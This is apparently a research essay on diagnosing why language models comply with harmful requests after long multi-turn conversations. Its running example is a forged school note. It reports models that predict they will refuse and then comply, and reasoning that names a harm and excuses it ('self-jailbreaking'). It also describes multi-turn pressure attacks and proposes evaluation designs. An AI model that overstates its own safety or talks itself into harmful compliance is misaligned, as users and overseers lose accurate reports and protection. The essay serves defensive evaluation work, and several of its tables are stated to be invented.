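Suppose the two readings are 4 and −1 after a neutral history, a gap of 5. If they are 2 and −3 after a history full of insistence and excuse notes, both have fallen by 2 and the gap is still 5, so only the scale has shifted. If they are instead 2 and −1 after that history, the gap has shrunk to 3, which is evidence of fading recognition.

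The probe also has to work on dialogues it wasn't trained on. All turns of a dialogue, and all dialogues about the same harmful aim, should therefore go into the same set, either training or test. At least one attack method should appear only in the test set, because the directions in Husieva and Alvarez's study transferred unevenly between methods.

The kinds of harm in the probe's training data also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ more between risk categories than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. So a probe trained mostly on violent requests might give the forged note a low score at both turn 1 and turn 30. If it does, the experimenter needs a better probe before concluding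 anything about what the conversation changed.

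## Asking the model whether the request is harmful

Asking the model whether a request is harmful works on any chatbot, including commercial ones that can't be probed. With an open model, the answer can also serve as a check on a probe like the one Husieva and Alvarez used to track harmfulness during multi-turn attacks.

Nobody appears to have published a test that copies a long conversation partway through, asks the model in the copy whether a request is harmful, and then discards the copy. The closest evidence comes mostly from single prompts. It helps us interpret a "yes" or a "no", but we can't use it to estimate how often the model's answer changes between turn 1 and turn 30.

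### How to ask without disturbing the conversation

The experimenter copies the schoolboy's chat at turn 30, after his message and before the reply, asks "Is the user's last request harmful?" in the copy, and then discards it. The original chat continues without the question, and the model either writes the forged note or refuses. The experimenter must first switch off any feature that carries memories between chats, or the question could still affect the original.

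The experimenter can easily make twenty copies of the conversation, ask the question in each, and report how often the model answers "yes". The question should point to the last request, because otherwise the model may judge the whole chat, including the boy's complaints and his story. After thirty turns of agreeing with him, the model may also be more inclined to say "yes" to anything, so half of the copies should ask whether the request is harmless rather than harmful.

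Each conversation then shows whether the model judged the note harmful and whether it wrote it. If the model calls the note harmful and writes it anyway, it could still recognise the deceit at that point. If it calls the note harmless and writes it, the refusal may have failed because the model became less able to recognise the deceit as the conversation went on. If it calls the note harmless and still refuses, its stated judgement is a poor guide to whatever produces its refusals.

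Like a probe reading, the model's answer at turn 30 needs to be compared with its answers to the same question in a new chat and after a benign conversation of equal length. Suppose the model calls the note harmful 95% of the time in a new chat, 94% after thirty turns about crop rotation, and 60% after the story and the insistence. Then something in the content of the boy's chat has made the model less likely to judge the note harmful. If the figure is also 60% after crop rotation, the more likely cause is length or general confusion.

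### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A model that calls everything harmful would pass this test, so the experimenter also has to ask about harmless requests, such as the thank-you letter. A hit is a harmful request that the model calls harmful, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it calls harmful. A standard measure of sensitivity, written *d*′, combines the two rates:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

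The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If the model answers "harmful" equally often for harmful and harmless requests, *d*′ is 0.

The numbers below are invented. The last two rows show two models after the same insistent conversation.

| Context | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ |
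|---|---|---|---|
| New chat, either model | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |
| Benign conversation, either model | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Insistent conversation, model A | 70% | 1% | 2.9 |
| Insistent conversation, model B | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |

Both models' hit rates fall from 90% to 70%. Model A still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as it did after the benign conversation, but it now labels fewer requests of either kind harmful. Model B has become worse at telling the two kinds apart.

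A refusal failure could follow in either case. If refusing depends on the model judging a request harmful, a stricter standard for "harmful" will let more forged notes through even if *d*′ hasn't moved. The experimenter should therefore report both rates as well as *d*′. (A rate of 0% or 100% makes *d*′ infinite. One usual correction adds half a hit and half a miss, which turns 20 hits out of 20 into 98%.)

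### Judging a request and predicting a reply

Of the questions "Is this request harmful?" and "Would you grant it?", only the second is about the model's behaviour. A model could correctly call the forged note deceitful, predict that it would refuse to write it, and then write it anyway.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models the second question. The study used 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new chat so that the prediction couldn't influence the reply. In this study, a hit is a refusal that the model correctly predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen.

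| Model | *d*′ | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% |

Llama matched Sonnet 4.5 on sensitivity but was wrong far more often, because it predicted too many refusals. Sonnet 4 made 63 errors, and in 60 of them it also predicted a refusal but then complied. Llama and Sonnet 4 therefore overestimated their own safety. GPT-5.2 did not, since in 55 of its 100 errors it predicted that it would comply but then refused.

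Predictions were least reliable where behaviour varied. On requests that GPT-5.2 refused 20% to 40% of the time, its predictions had a *d*′ of only 0.51. A conversation that weakens refusals probably also makes them more variable, so a model's predictions may be worst around turn 30. Gondil lists the lack of any conversation history as a limitation. To diagnose a refusal failure, it is safer to ask the model whether the request is harmful and observe whether it refuses than to ask it to predict its own refusal.

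### Recognition on demand

The main weakness of self-assessment is that the question draws the model's attention to harm. A "yes" in the copy shows that the model can recognise the deceit when prompted, but in the original it may have written the note without considering whether the request was harmful.

A model may classify far more requests as harmful than it refuses. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, gave seven models 500 harmful requests in disguised wording, once to answer and once to classify as harmful or not. Qwen2.5-72B classified all of them as harmful but resisted only 21% when answering. It may have noticed the harm each time and complied anyway, or noticed it only when the classification question told it what to look for. Because the 100% comes from harmful requests alone, a model that classified every oddly worded prompt as harmful would score just as well.

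An experimenter can come closer to measuring spontaneous recognition by asking less pointed questions in separate copies of the conversation. The mildest might be "Summarise what the user wants". If the model replies that the boy wants a forged note to get out of swimming, it has registered the deceit without a hint. If it replies "an absence note for Thursday" but answers "yes" to the direct question, it recognises the harm only when asked about it. Even the mild question directs the model back to the request, though, and a short summary might leave out the deceit.

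### Reasoning that names the harm and excuses it

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and sometimes mention harm in those steps without being asked about it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that this reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In the schoolboy's case, the model might note that the letter would deceive the school, then suppose that his mother has probably asked him to type it, although he never claimed that she had, and write the letter.

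The models they tested had received extra training in subjects such as maths or coding. On 313 plainly harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the versions with reasoning training gave them 60% to 95% of the time. Between 20% and 60% of those harmful answers followed at least one sentence that excused the request. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked outright whether the requests were safe, the reasoning models called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. (All of the requests were harmful, so this test has no false-alarm rate either.)

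This is better evidence of spontaneous recognition than a "yes" in a copy of the conversation, and it shows that recognition may not last until the answer. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach measured the model's internal readings before and after a sentence containing an excuse, then regenerated the sentence until it contained none. The original sentences lowered the reading for perceived harm by 2.9 on average, while the replacements left it almost unchanged. Raising the reading again after the excuse produced more refusals. The excuse therefore seems to weaken recognition within a single reply, even without earlier turns.

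For a reasoning model, "just before the final reply" could mean before or after the reasoning. The model could judge the request harmful in a copy of the conversation made before the reasoning starts and harmless in one made after it. The experimenter should take copies at both points, because a change in judgement between them would place the failure in the model's reasoning and not in the boy's earlier messages.

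A model can make excuses for complying in its reasoning and still answer safely. After Yong and Bach added a little safety training, about 37% of one model's safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. Anyone sorting reasoning by type of failure therefore needs to check the final answer too. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) uses both. It has one category for models that spot the risk but answer a supposedly harmless version of the request, and another for models that provide the harmful content with a warning. Reasoning that doesn't mention harm is more difficult to classify, since a model may recognize harm without writing it down.

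### Harm that the model has to infer

In all of these studies, each harmful request is in one place, but a long conversation may spread the evidence across many turns. The boy might mention at turn 4 that the school accepts only notes from parents, at turn 15 that his mother mustn't hear about Thursday, and at turn 30 ask for "the letter we need". The model has to combine these facts before it can recognise any deceit.

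Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They presented each of 100 harmful requests in four ways, either stating it outright or splitting it into pieces that required increasingly difficult reasoning to combine. They tested each version without filler and inside 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books, always ending with the same neutral instruction. The table gives the average share of safe responses across 15 models.

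| Harmful aim | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two complementary pieces | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces in a chain | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces with a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Having to infer the aim lowered the share of safe responses by 40 to 48 points even without filler, a drop that neither length nor a persistent user can explain. Filler lowered the share by another 12 to 15 points when the aim had to be inferred and by 5 when it was stated, although a few models became safer with length. "Safe" here covers every response short of full compliance, including vague and incomplete answers.

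A model may respond safely only because it failed to combine the pieces. To check for this, Fu and colleagues divided up harmless aims in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 95% to 100% of them at every length, so this failure probably explains few of its safe responses. The check is hardly necessary for its unsafe responses, because a model can't fully serve an aim that it hasn't worked out.

But working out a request's aim is different from recognising that the aim is harmful. Fu and colleagues looked for this recognition in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on 900 cases with 16,000 tokens of filler. At the lowest reasoning effort, 72.7% of all cases were unsafe responses in which the reasoning never identified the harm, and another 20.3% were harmful answers with a warning. At the highest effort, the figures were 13.0% and 10.0%. This suggests that the model often fails to recognise harm when it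 reasons briefly. However, the reasoning averaged 311 characters at low effort and 3,884 at high effort, so in some of the low-effort cases the model may have recognised the harm without writing it down.

Fu and colleagues used single long prompts and compared compliance rather than explicit harm judgements. Their design could easily include asking the model, in a copy of the context that is then discarded, whether the combined aim is harmful. If the model answered "yes" in most of the cases it got wrong, it could recognise the inferred harm but either hadn't done so unprompted or had done so without acting on it.

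### Asking in the live conversation

If the experimenter asks the question in the original conversation instead of a copy, the question becomes a treatment because the model's answer stays in the transcript. If that answer describes the note as deceitful, the model may then be less likely to write it.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, show how large this effect can be. They altered two open models to comply with almost any harmful request. The versions trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers still judged such requests harmful about as well as the unaltered models did. When these versions were instructed to reflect on safety first, their average harm score on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 5.00 to 1.00 for Qwen and to 2.70 for Llama. Measuring harm only after the reflection would therefore have made the altered Qwen model look safe.

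Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works because the model can still judge harm. Versions fine-tuned on harmful answers had largely lost this ability, and Kabir and Tiganj argue that these versions ignored the reflection. This explanation fits the result for Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, but not for Llama, whose score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, about as much as in the version that could still judge harm.

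In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models assess the user's intent in writing and decide whether to comply or refuse before each reply in a multi-turn conversation. They first gave models this instruction without additional training, then trained them with a reward for deciding correctly at the last turn. The figures for safe replies are averages over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the last two columns show refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest and a similar set, XSB.

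| Model and condition | Safe replies to attacks | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, normal | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Assess and decide, untrained | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Assess and decide, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, normal | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Assess and decide, untrained | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Assess and decide, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

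The instruction alone made Qwen3-8B much safer, but it also more than doubled the model's refusals of harmless prompts, so part of the gain may come from general caution. The effect on Llama was small, and it almost disappeared (60.5%) when the instruction offered a third option of redirecting the user.

The trained models also help to separate recognising harm from acting on it. Ma and colleagues retrained Llama without the decision step, and safety fell on every set of attacks. On attacks written by people, it fell below that of the untrained model with no defence. Removing the assessment step instead did much less damage and mainly led to more refusals of harmless requests. Describing what the user wants is evidently not enough if the model doesn't also commit to a response. Recognition still matters, because a model can't choose correctly between complying and refusing without some internal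 assessment, whether or not it writes one.

Another test replaced the model's assessment and decision on the last turns of 104 attacks with standard text ending in a fixed decision to refuse or comply. When the decision was to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. When it was to comply, the untrained models' safety fell sharply, while the trained models stayed much safer. So the stated decision does influence the reply, but the test can't separate its effect from that of the whole passage, because the standard text replaced the assessment too.

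### Testing reminders

Asking the model during the conversation whether a request is harmful can remind it to consider safety. That spoils the question as a measurement, but developers may want the effect, since such a reminder could restore refusals late in a conversation. Seeing which kind of failure the reminder fixes could also help with diagnosis.

Ding and colleagues tested a reminder placed around single harmful requests. Their results can be split by whether the model had classified the request as harmful. The second row of the table is the overall compliance rate minus the first row, which assumes both figures cover the same requests.

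| Share of all requests | Llama-3.1-8B, without and with reminder | Qwen2.5-7B, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Judged harmful, complied | 21%, then 2% | 62%, then 21% |
| Judged harmless, complied | 13%, then 9% | 19%, then 20% |

Nearly all the improvement came from requests the models could already recognise as harmful. The reminder seems to have helped them act on that judgement more than notice harm they had missed. If the same holds at turn 30, a reminder that restores the refusal would be weak evidence that the model could still recognise the harm. It wouldn't be evidence of dilution, because these reminders worked on short prompts with no history.

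Only one small pilot seems to have compared the timing of reminders over a conversation. Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They ran three 12-turn conversations for each of nine invented user personas. One conversation had periodic grounding (repeated prompts that, as the name suggests, steer the model back towards established facts), one had a single safety framing, and one had neither. Two GPT models scored how far the assistant had endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. The pilot did not measure refusals of harmful requests.

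Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The *p*-value was 0.0078, close to the smallest this test can give with nine personas (0.0039). But periodic grounding and the single framing differed by only 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so repetition had no detectable benefit. If dilution weakens an early instruction, twelve turns may be too few to detect the effect.

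Liu and colleagues removed the reminders from the transcripts before scoring, so that the judges couldn't see which condition they were reading. A simple classifier still identified the condition from the assistant's text in 15 of the 27 conversations, against 9 expected by chance. Judges could have picked up the same differences in style and favoured one condition.

The design would transfer easily to the schoolboy's chat. One version of the history would have no reminder, another would have one at the start, a third would have one every five turns, and a fourth would have one only just before the request for the forged note. If dilution has weakened the early instruction, the late reminder should help more than the early one, and its advantage should grow with the length of the chat. Messages of equal length about something neutral, such as British spelling, would control for the interruption.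 A separate copy of each version should end with the request for the thank-you letter instead, to detect whether the reminder makes the model more cautious in general.

The reminder's wording needs as much care as its timing. *TRACE* (2026) includes a reminder for multi-turn conversations that tells the model to behave responsibly, review the whole history, look for gradual steering and reframed requests, and avoid refusing merely because a topic is sensitive. If this reminder restored the refusal at turn 30, any of these instructions could be responsible. The instruction to behave responsibly adds no information about the boy's request, but the instruction to review the history could help the model recognise the deceit again. An experimenter could test these two instructions separately and, after each, ask for a harm judgement in a discarded copy of the conversation. This would show whether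 the reminder had changed the model's judgement or only its willingness to refuse.

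## One experiment that combines the designs

Researchers have tried these designs on different models, with different requests and judges, so it is hard to use one study's padding result to interpret another's shuffling result. Running all the designs on the same conversations would solve that problem, but nobody appears to have done it. This section describes a hypothetical experiment with invented results.

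### Five versions of each conversation

Suppose an experimenter has 200 conversations of about thirty turns, in which users work towards harmful aims comparable to the schoolboy's forged note. The experimenter keeps all 200, including those in which the model never complied, because conversations chosen for the model's compliance would show less of it after almost any edit. For each conversation, the experimenter writes a final request that states the aim plainly and makes sense on its own, so the verbatim re-ask and the explicit re-ask are the same test.

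That request then ends five versions of the conversation, called arms.

| Arm | Text before the final request | Compliance (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The recorded conversation | 60% |
| Neutral | Harmless dialogue with the same number of turns and tokens | 15% |
| Shuffled | The recorded turns in another order that still makes sense | 40% |
| Paraphrased | The recorded turns in new words, with the same meaning and order | 58% |
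| None | Nothing | 10% |

In every arm, the experimenter also asks the model whether the request is harmful, using a copy of the conversation that is then discarded. The experimenter repeats both measurements with the thank-you letter as a harmless control. Suppose the model writes good thank-you letters in all five arms and almost never calls the request for one harmful.

### Dividing up the increase

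The original history raises compliance by 50 points, from 10% to 60%. The neutral arm divides that increase in two:

60 − 10 = (15 − 10) + (60 − 15) = 5 + 45

Length accounts for 5 points and the history's content for 45. "Length" here includes any effect that thirty turns of any chat would have, such as dilution by unrelated text. "Content" includes the insistence, the reframing and the precedents, but also any text similar enough to the request to compete with it for attention, so we can't yet attribute all 45 points to pressure.

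The calculation also assumes that the two effects add up. If the boy's insistence works only in a long chat, the 45 points depend on length as well, but the calculation would still attribute all of them to content. A sixth arm that fits the insistence and the excuse note into three turns would test this.

Paraphrasing lowers compliance by only 2 points, so the exact wording matters little, and editing a history doesn't by itself change compliance much. This makes it more credible that the 20-point drop from shuffling comes from the change in order. Even after shuffling, compliance is 25 points higher than in the neutral arm, so more than half of the content effect doesn't depend on the original order.

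The model complies in 120 of the original conversations, and in 102 of those (85%) it calls the request harmful in the copy. If the other 18 failed only because the model missed the harm, they would account for 9 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the failures therefore need another explanation. Most likely, the conversation influenced the model's decision without changing its judgement of harm. But asking the question may have revived that judgement, so the 85% measures only how often the model recognises the harm when asked.

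If the model also calls the request harmful in 76 of the 80 refusals (95%), its stated judgement barely distinguishes the requests it refuses from those it grants. We would expect this if something other than recognition decides whether the model refuses.

### Three other possible results

The next table repeats the first result and adds three more. The last column gives the share of original-arm failures in which the model judged the request harmful. All figures are invented percentages.

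| Pattern | Original | Neutral | Shuffled | Paraphrased | None | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the decision | 60 | 15 | 40 | 58 | 10 | 85 |
| Dilution | 60 | 55 | 59 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Fading recognition | 60 | 15 | 45 | 57 | 10 | 20 |
| Mixed | 60 | 35 | 48 | 57 | 10 | 50 |

In the dilution pattern, length accounts for 45 points and content for 5. Shuffling and paraphrasing make almost no difference because they leave the amount of text unchanged. The 80% fits a model that recognises the harm but gives too little weight to a distant safety instruction, and also one that overlooked the request until the question pointed to it. If the thank-you letters had got worse in the neutral arm too, a general loss of competence would be another possible explanation.

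The fading-recognition pattern has nearly the same compliance rates as the pressure pattern, so an experimenter who ran all five arms could tell them apart only by asking the model whether the request is harmful. In the fading-recognition pattern, the model calls the request harmless in 96 of its 120 failures. If it calls the same requests harmful 95% of the time with no history, then the content of the conversation caused the failures by weakening the model's recognition of harm.

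The mixed pattern is ambiguous. Length and content each account for 25 points, and the model recognises the harm in half of its failures. Length may hide the request in some conversations while insistence changes the decision in others, or both may slightly weaken recognition in every conversation. The 70 failures in the neutral arm might help. If the model judged nearly all of those requests harmless, length probably weakens recognition. If it judged half of them harmful, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

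### The size of the errors

With 200 independent cases per arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 60% and 40% is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 points either way. The true effect of shuffling could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 30 points. By the same formula, the content effect is 45 points give or take 8, and the length effect is 5 give or take 6.5. The data are therefore compatible with no length effect at all. To detect a real rise from 10% to 15% in four experiments out of five, the experimenter would need about 680 conversations per arm.

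That formula treats the arms as if they contained different conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question first and then the error of those differences. Miller mostly discusses comparisons between two models, but the method works equally well for one model with two histories. Suppose the 200 conversations divide like this:

| | Complies after shuffled history | Refuses after shuffled history |
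|---|---|---|
| **Complies after original history** | 70 | 50 |
| **Refuses after original history** | 10 | 70 |

The difference is still 20 points (50 − 10 = 40 conversations out of 200), but its margin of error drops from 10 points to 7. This is because some requests are easy to refuse after any history and others are hard, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison.

Generating several replies per conversation also reduces the error that comes from the randomness of each reply. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference that a paired comparison would reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, four answers would cut it to 8.8, and an unlimited number would cut it only to 6.6. Getting below that limit requires more questions, or in this experiment, more conversations.

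How much an experiment gains depends on how random the replies are. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that random variation in the answers contributed more error than the choice of questions in most of the tests studied. On 164 coding problems, pairing reduced the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to 8, and averaging many answers reduced it further to between 2 and 4. These tests all scored whether answers were correct, so refusals may behave differently.

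Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness. At zero, a conversation with a 55% chance of compliance would always end in compliance, and one with a 45% chance would always end in refusal. The replies to each conversation would no longer vary, but the conversations would differ more from each other. In one of Miller's examples, the variation between conversations triples.

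A second run of the original arm shows how much the results change by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because two samples from the same model under the same conditions should show no difference. Suppose the second run changes 20 of the 200 outcomes, ten in each direction. Paraphrasing also changes 20, with 12 switching to refusal and 8 to compliance, which looks like chance. Shuffling changes 60, far more than chance would explain. The small number of changes on the rerun also means the model answers most of these conversations the same way every time, so extra replies would help less than in Miller's example.

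Kaplan also recommends stating how large a change an experiment could have missed. For paraphrasing, the paired result is a drop of 2 points with a margin of 4.4. The experimenter can therefore report that any loss was probably no more than about 6 points, which is more informative than "no significant effect".

Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four models with no real difference between them. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The paper recommends an overall test first, followed by pairwise comparisons with a correction. This experiment needs only four comparisons, which the experimenter can name in advance: original with neutral,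 neutral with none, original with shuffled, and original with paraphrased. Dividing the permitted error rate among the four widens the margin for shuffling from 7 points to 9.

### Why 6,000 replies are not 6,000 cases

The 200 original conversations contain about 6,000 replies, and scoring all of them would seem to give a much larger sample. But replies from one conversation aren't independent, because a model that has given way once is likely to do so again. If each conversation has *m* replies with an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

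1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 30 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 within each conversation, the design effect is 9.7, so the 6,000 replies carry about as much information as 620 independent ones. If each conversation were either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the replies would carry as much information as 200 independent ones.

Real design effects vary too much to guess. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports them for differences between models on an exam benchmark covering 14 subjects. The median was 1.88, but one pair of models had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between them came mostly from particular subjects. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test.

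Scoring only the final reply avoids this problem within each conversation. If replies are repeated, averaging them for each conversation before calculating margins of error also avoids it. But conversations can still be related. Suppose the 200 conversations cover only 20 harmful aims, with ten conversations each, and the effect of shuffling has a correlation of 0.2 among conversations with the same aim. The design effect is then 2.8, and the paired margin of error grows from 7 points to 12.

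Standard corrections handle this if there are enough aims. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for calculating errors when answers are paired or come in related groups. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that such corrections underestimate the error when there are few groups, as in benchmarks with two to ten sources. Two hundred conversations about five aims would have this problem. It is safer to collect 200 aims with one conversation each, or as close to that as the budget allows.

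### Checking the judge in every arm

An imperfect judge does less damage if it makes the same errors in every arm. Suppose it correctly labels a share *h* of the granted requests as granted and wrongly labels a share *f* of the refusals as granted. If the true compliance rate is *p*, the judge reports

*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

With *h* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05 in both arms, every measured difference is 85% of its true size. A content effect of 45 points would be measured as about 38, which leads to the same conclusion.

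Judge errors that differ between conditions can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose true compliance is 10% both with no history and after the neutral dialogue, but replies late in a chat are friendlier, so the judge mistakes 10% of those refusals for compliance instead of 5%. Measured compliance would then be 13.5% with no history and 18% after the dialogue. That gap of 4.5 points is almost as large as the length effect in the worked result. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which a judge that is three points less sensitive to one version of a product turns a true improvement of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. Collecting more cases would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

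The experimenter should therefore hide from the judge which arm each reply came from, and have people label a sample of replies from all five arms. The labels need to cover every arm because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy depended on how a reply was elicited and which model wrote it. Adding more judges wouldn't replace the human labels. On some types of request, the paper's judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

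The sample should be random within each arm. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats labelling only suspicious or borderline items as a departure from proper sampling, though it is a natural way to save time. With estimates of *h* and *f* for each arm, the experimenter can correct the reported rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in *h* and *f*. That uncertainty can be large. If the experimenter labels 100 replies in the neutral arm and finds 85 refusals, five of which the judge wrongly flagged, the estimate of *f* is 6%, give or take 5 points. That is precise enough to establish a content effect of 45 points but not a length effect of 5. With one reply per conversation, though,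 the whole experiment produces only 1,000 final replies, so people could label all of them without using an automatic judge.

### What to run first

The full experiment has four arms with long histories, 200 conversations in each, and four measurements per conversation. If a history averages 15,000 tokens, that requires processing about 48 million tokens. An experimenter who can't process that many can start by measuring only compliance with the final request in the original arm and the arm with no history, which requires 3 million tokens in total. If compliance is about the same in both, the history hasn't weakened refusals, and there is no failure for the other arms to explain.

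If there is a gap, the experimenter should run the neutral arm next and ask the harm question in both the original and neutral arms. This step needs fewer than 200 conversations. With 50, the content effect would be 45 ± 17 points in the pressure pattern and 5 ± 19 points in the dilution pattern, so the experimenter could still tell the two apart. The thank-you letter also belongs at this stage.

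The third step depends on the result. If content accounts for most of the increase, the experimenter can run the shuffled and paraphrased arms together to find which features of the history matter. If length accounts for most of it, those arms would probably reveal almost nothing, and it would be better to vary the request's share of the text while keeping the total length fixed, or to repeat the safety instruction near the end.

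All five arms and the harm question work on commercial models if the interface accepts a history with edited replies. The provider's safety filters might still block more requests in some arms than in others. Running an open model on the experimenter's own computers avoids this problem.

Measuring attention, reading a harm probe and patching activations all require open weights. Patching is most useful for the mixed pattern. If restoring the harm reading to the level it has in a new chat brings back refusals after the original history but not after the neutral dialogue, the content of the history probably undermines refusals by weakening the model's recognition of harm, while length undermines them in some other way.

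Internal readings can also reveal a change that doesn't show in the replies. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice, some of which was harmful. The model's internal readings shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning switched on, its answers hardly changed until that share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the answers shifted steadily too. Kaplan changed the model's weights, not its conversation history, so a long chat may not have the same effect. Still, if a model's reasoning can be switched off, running the original and neutral arms both ways would show whether reasoning keeps part of the history's effect from appearing in the replies.
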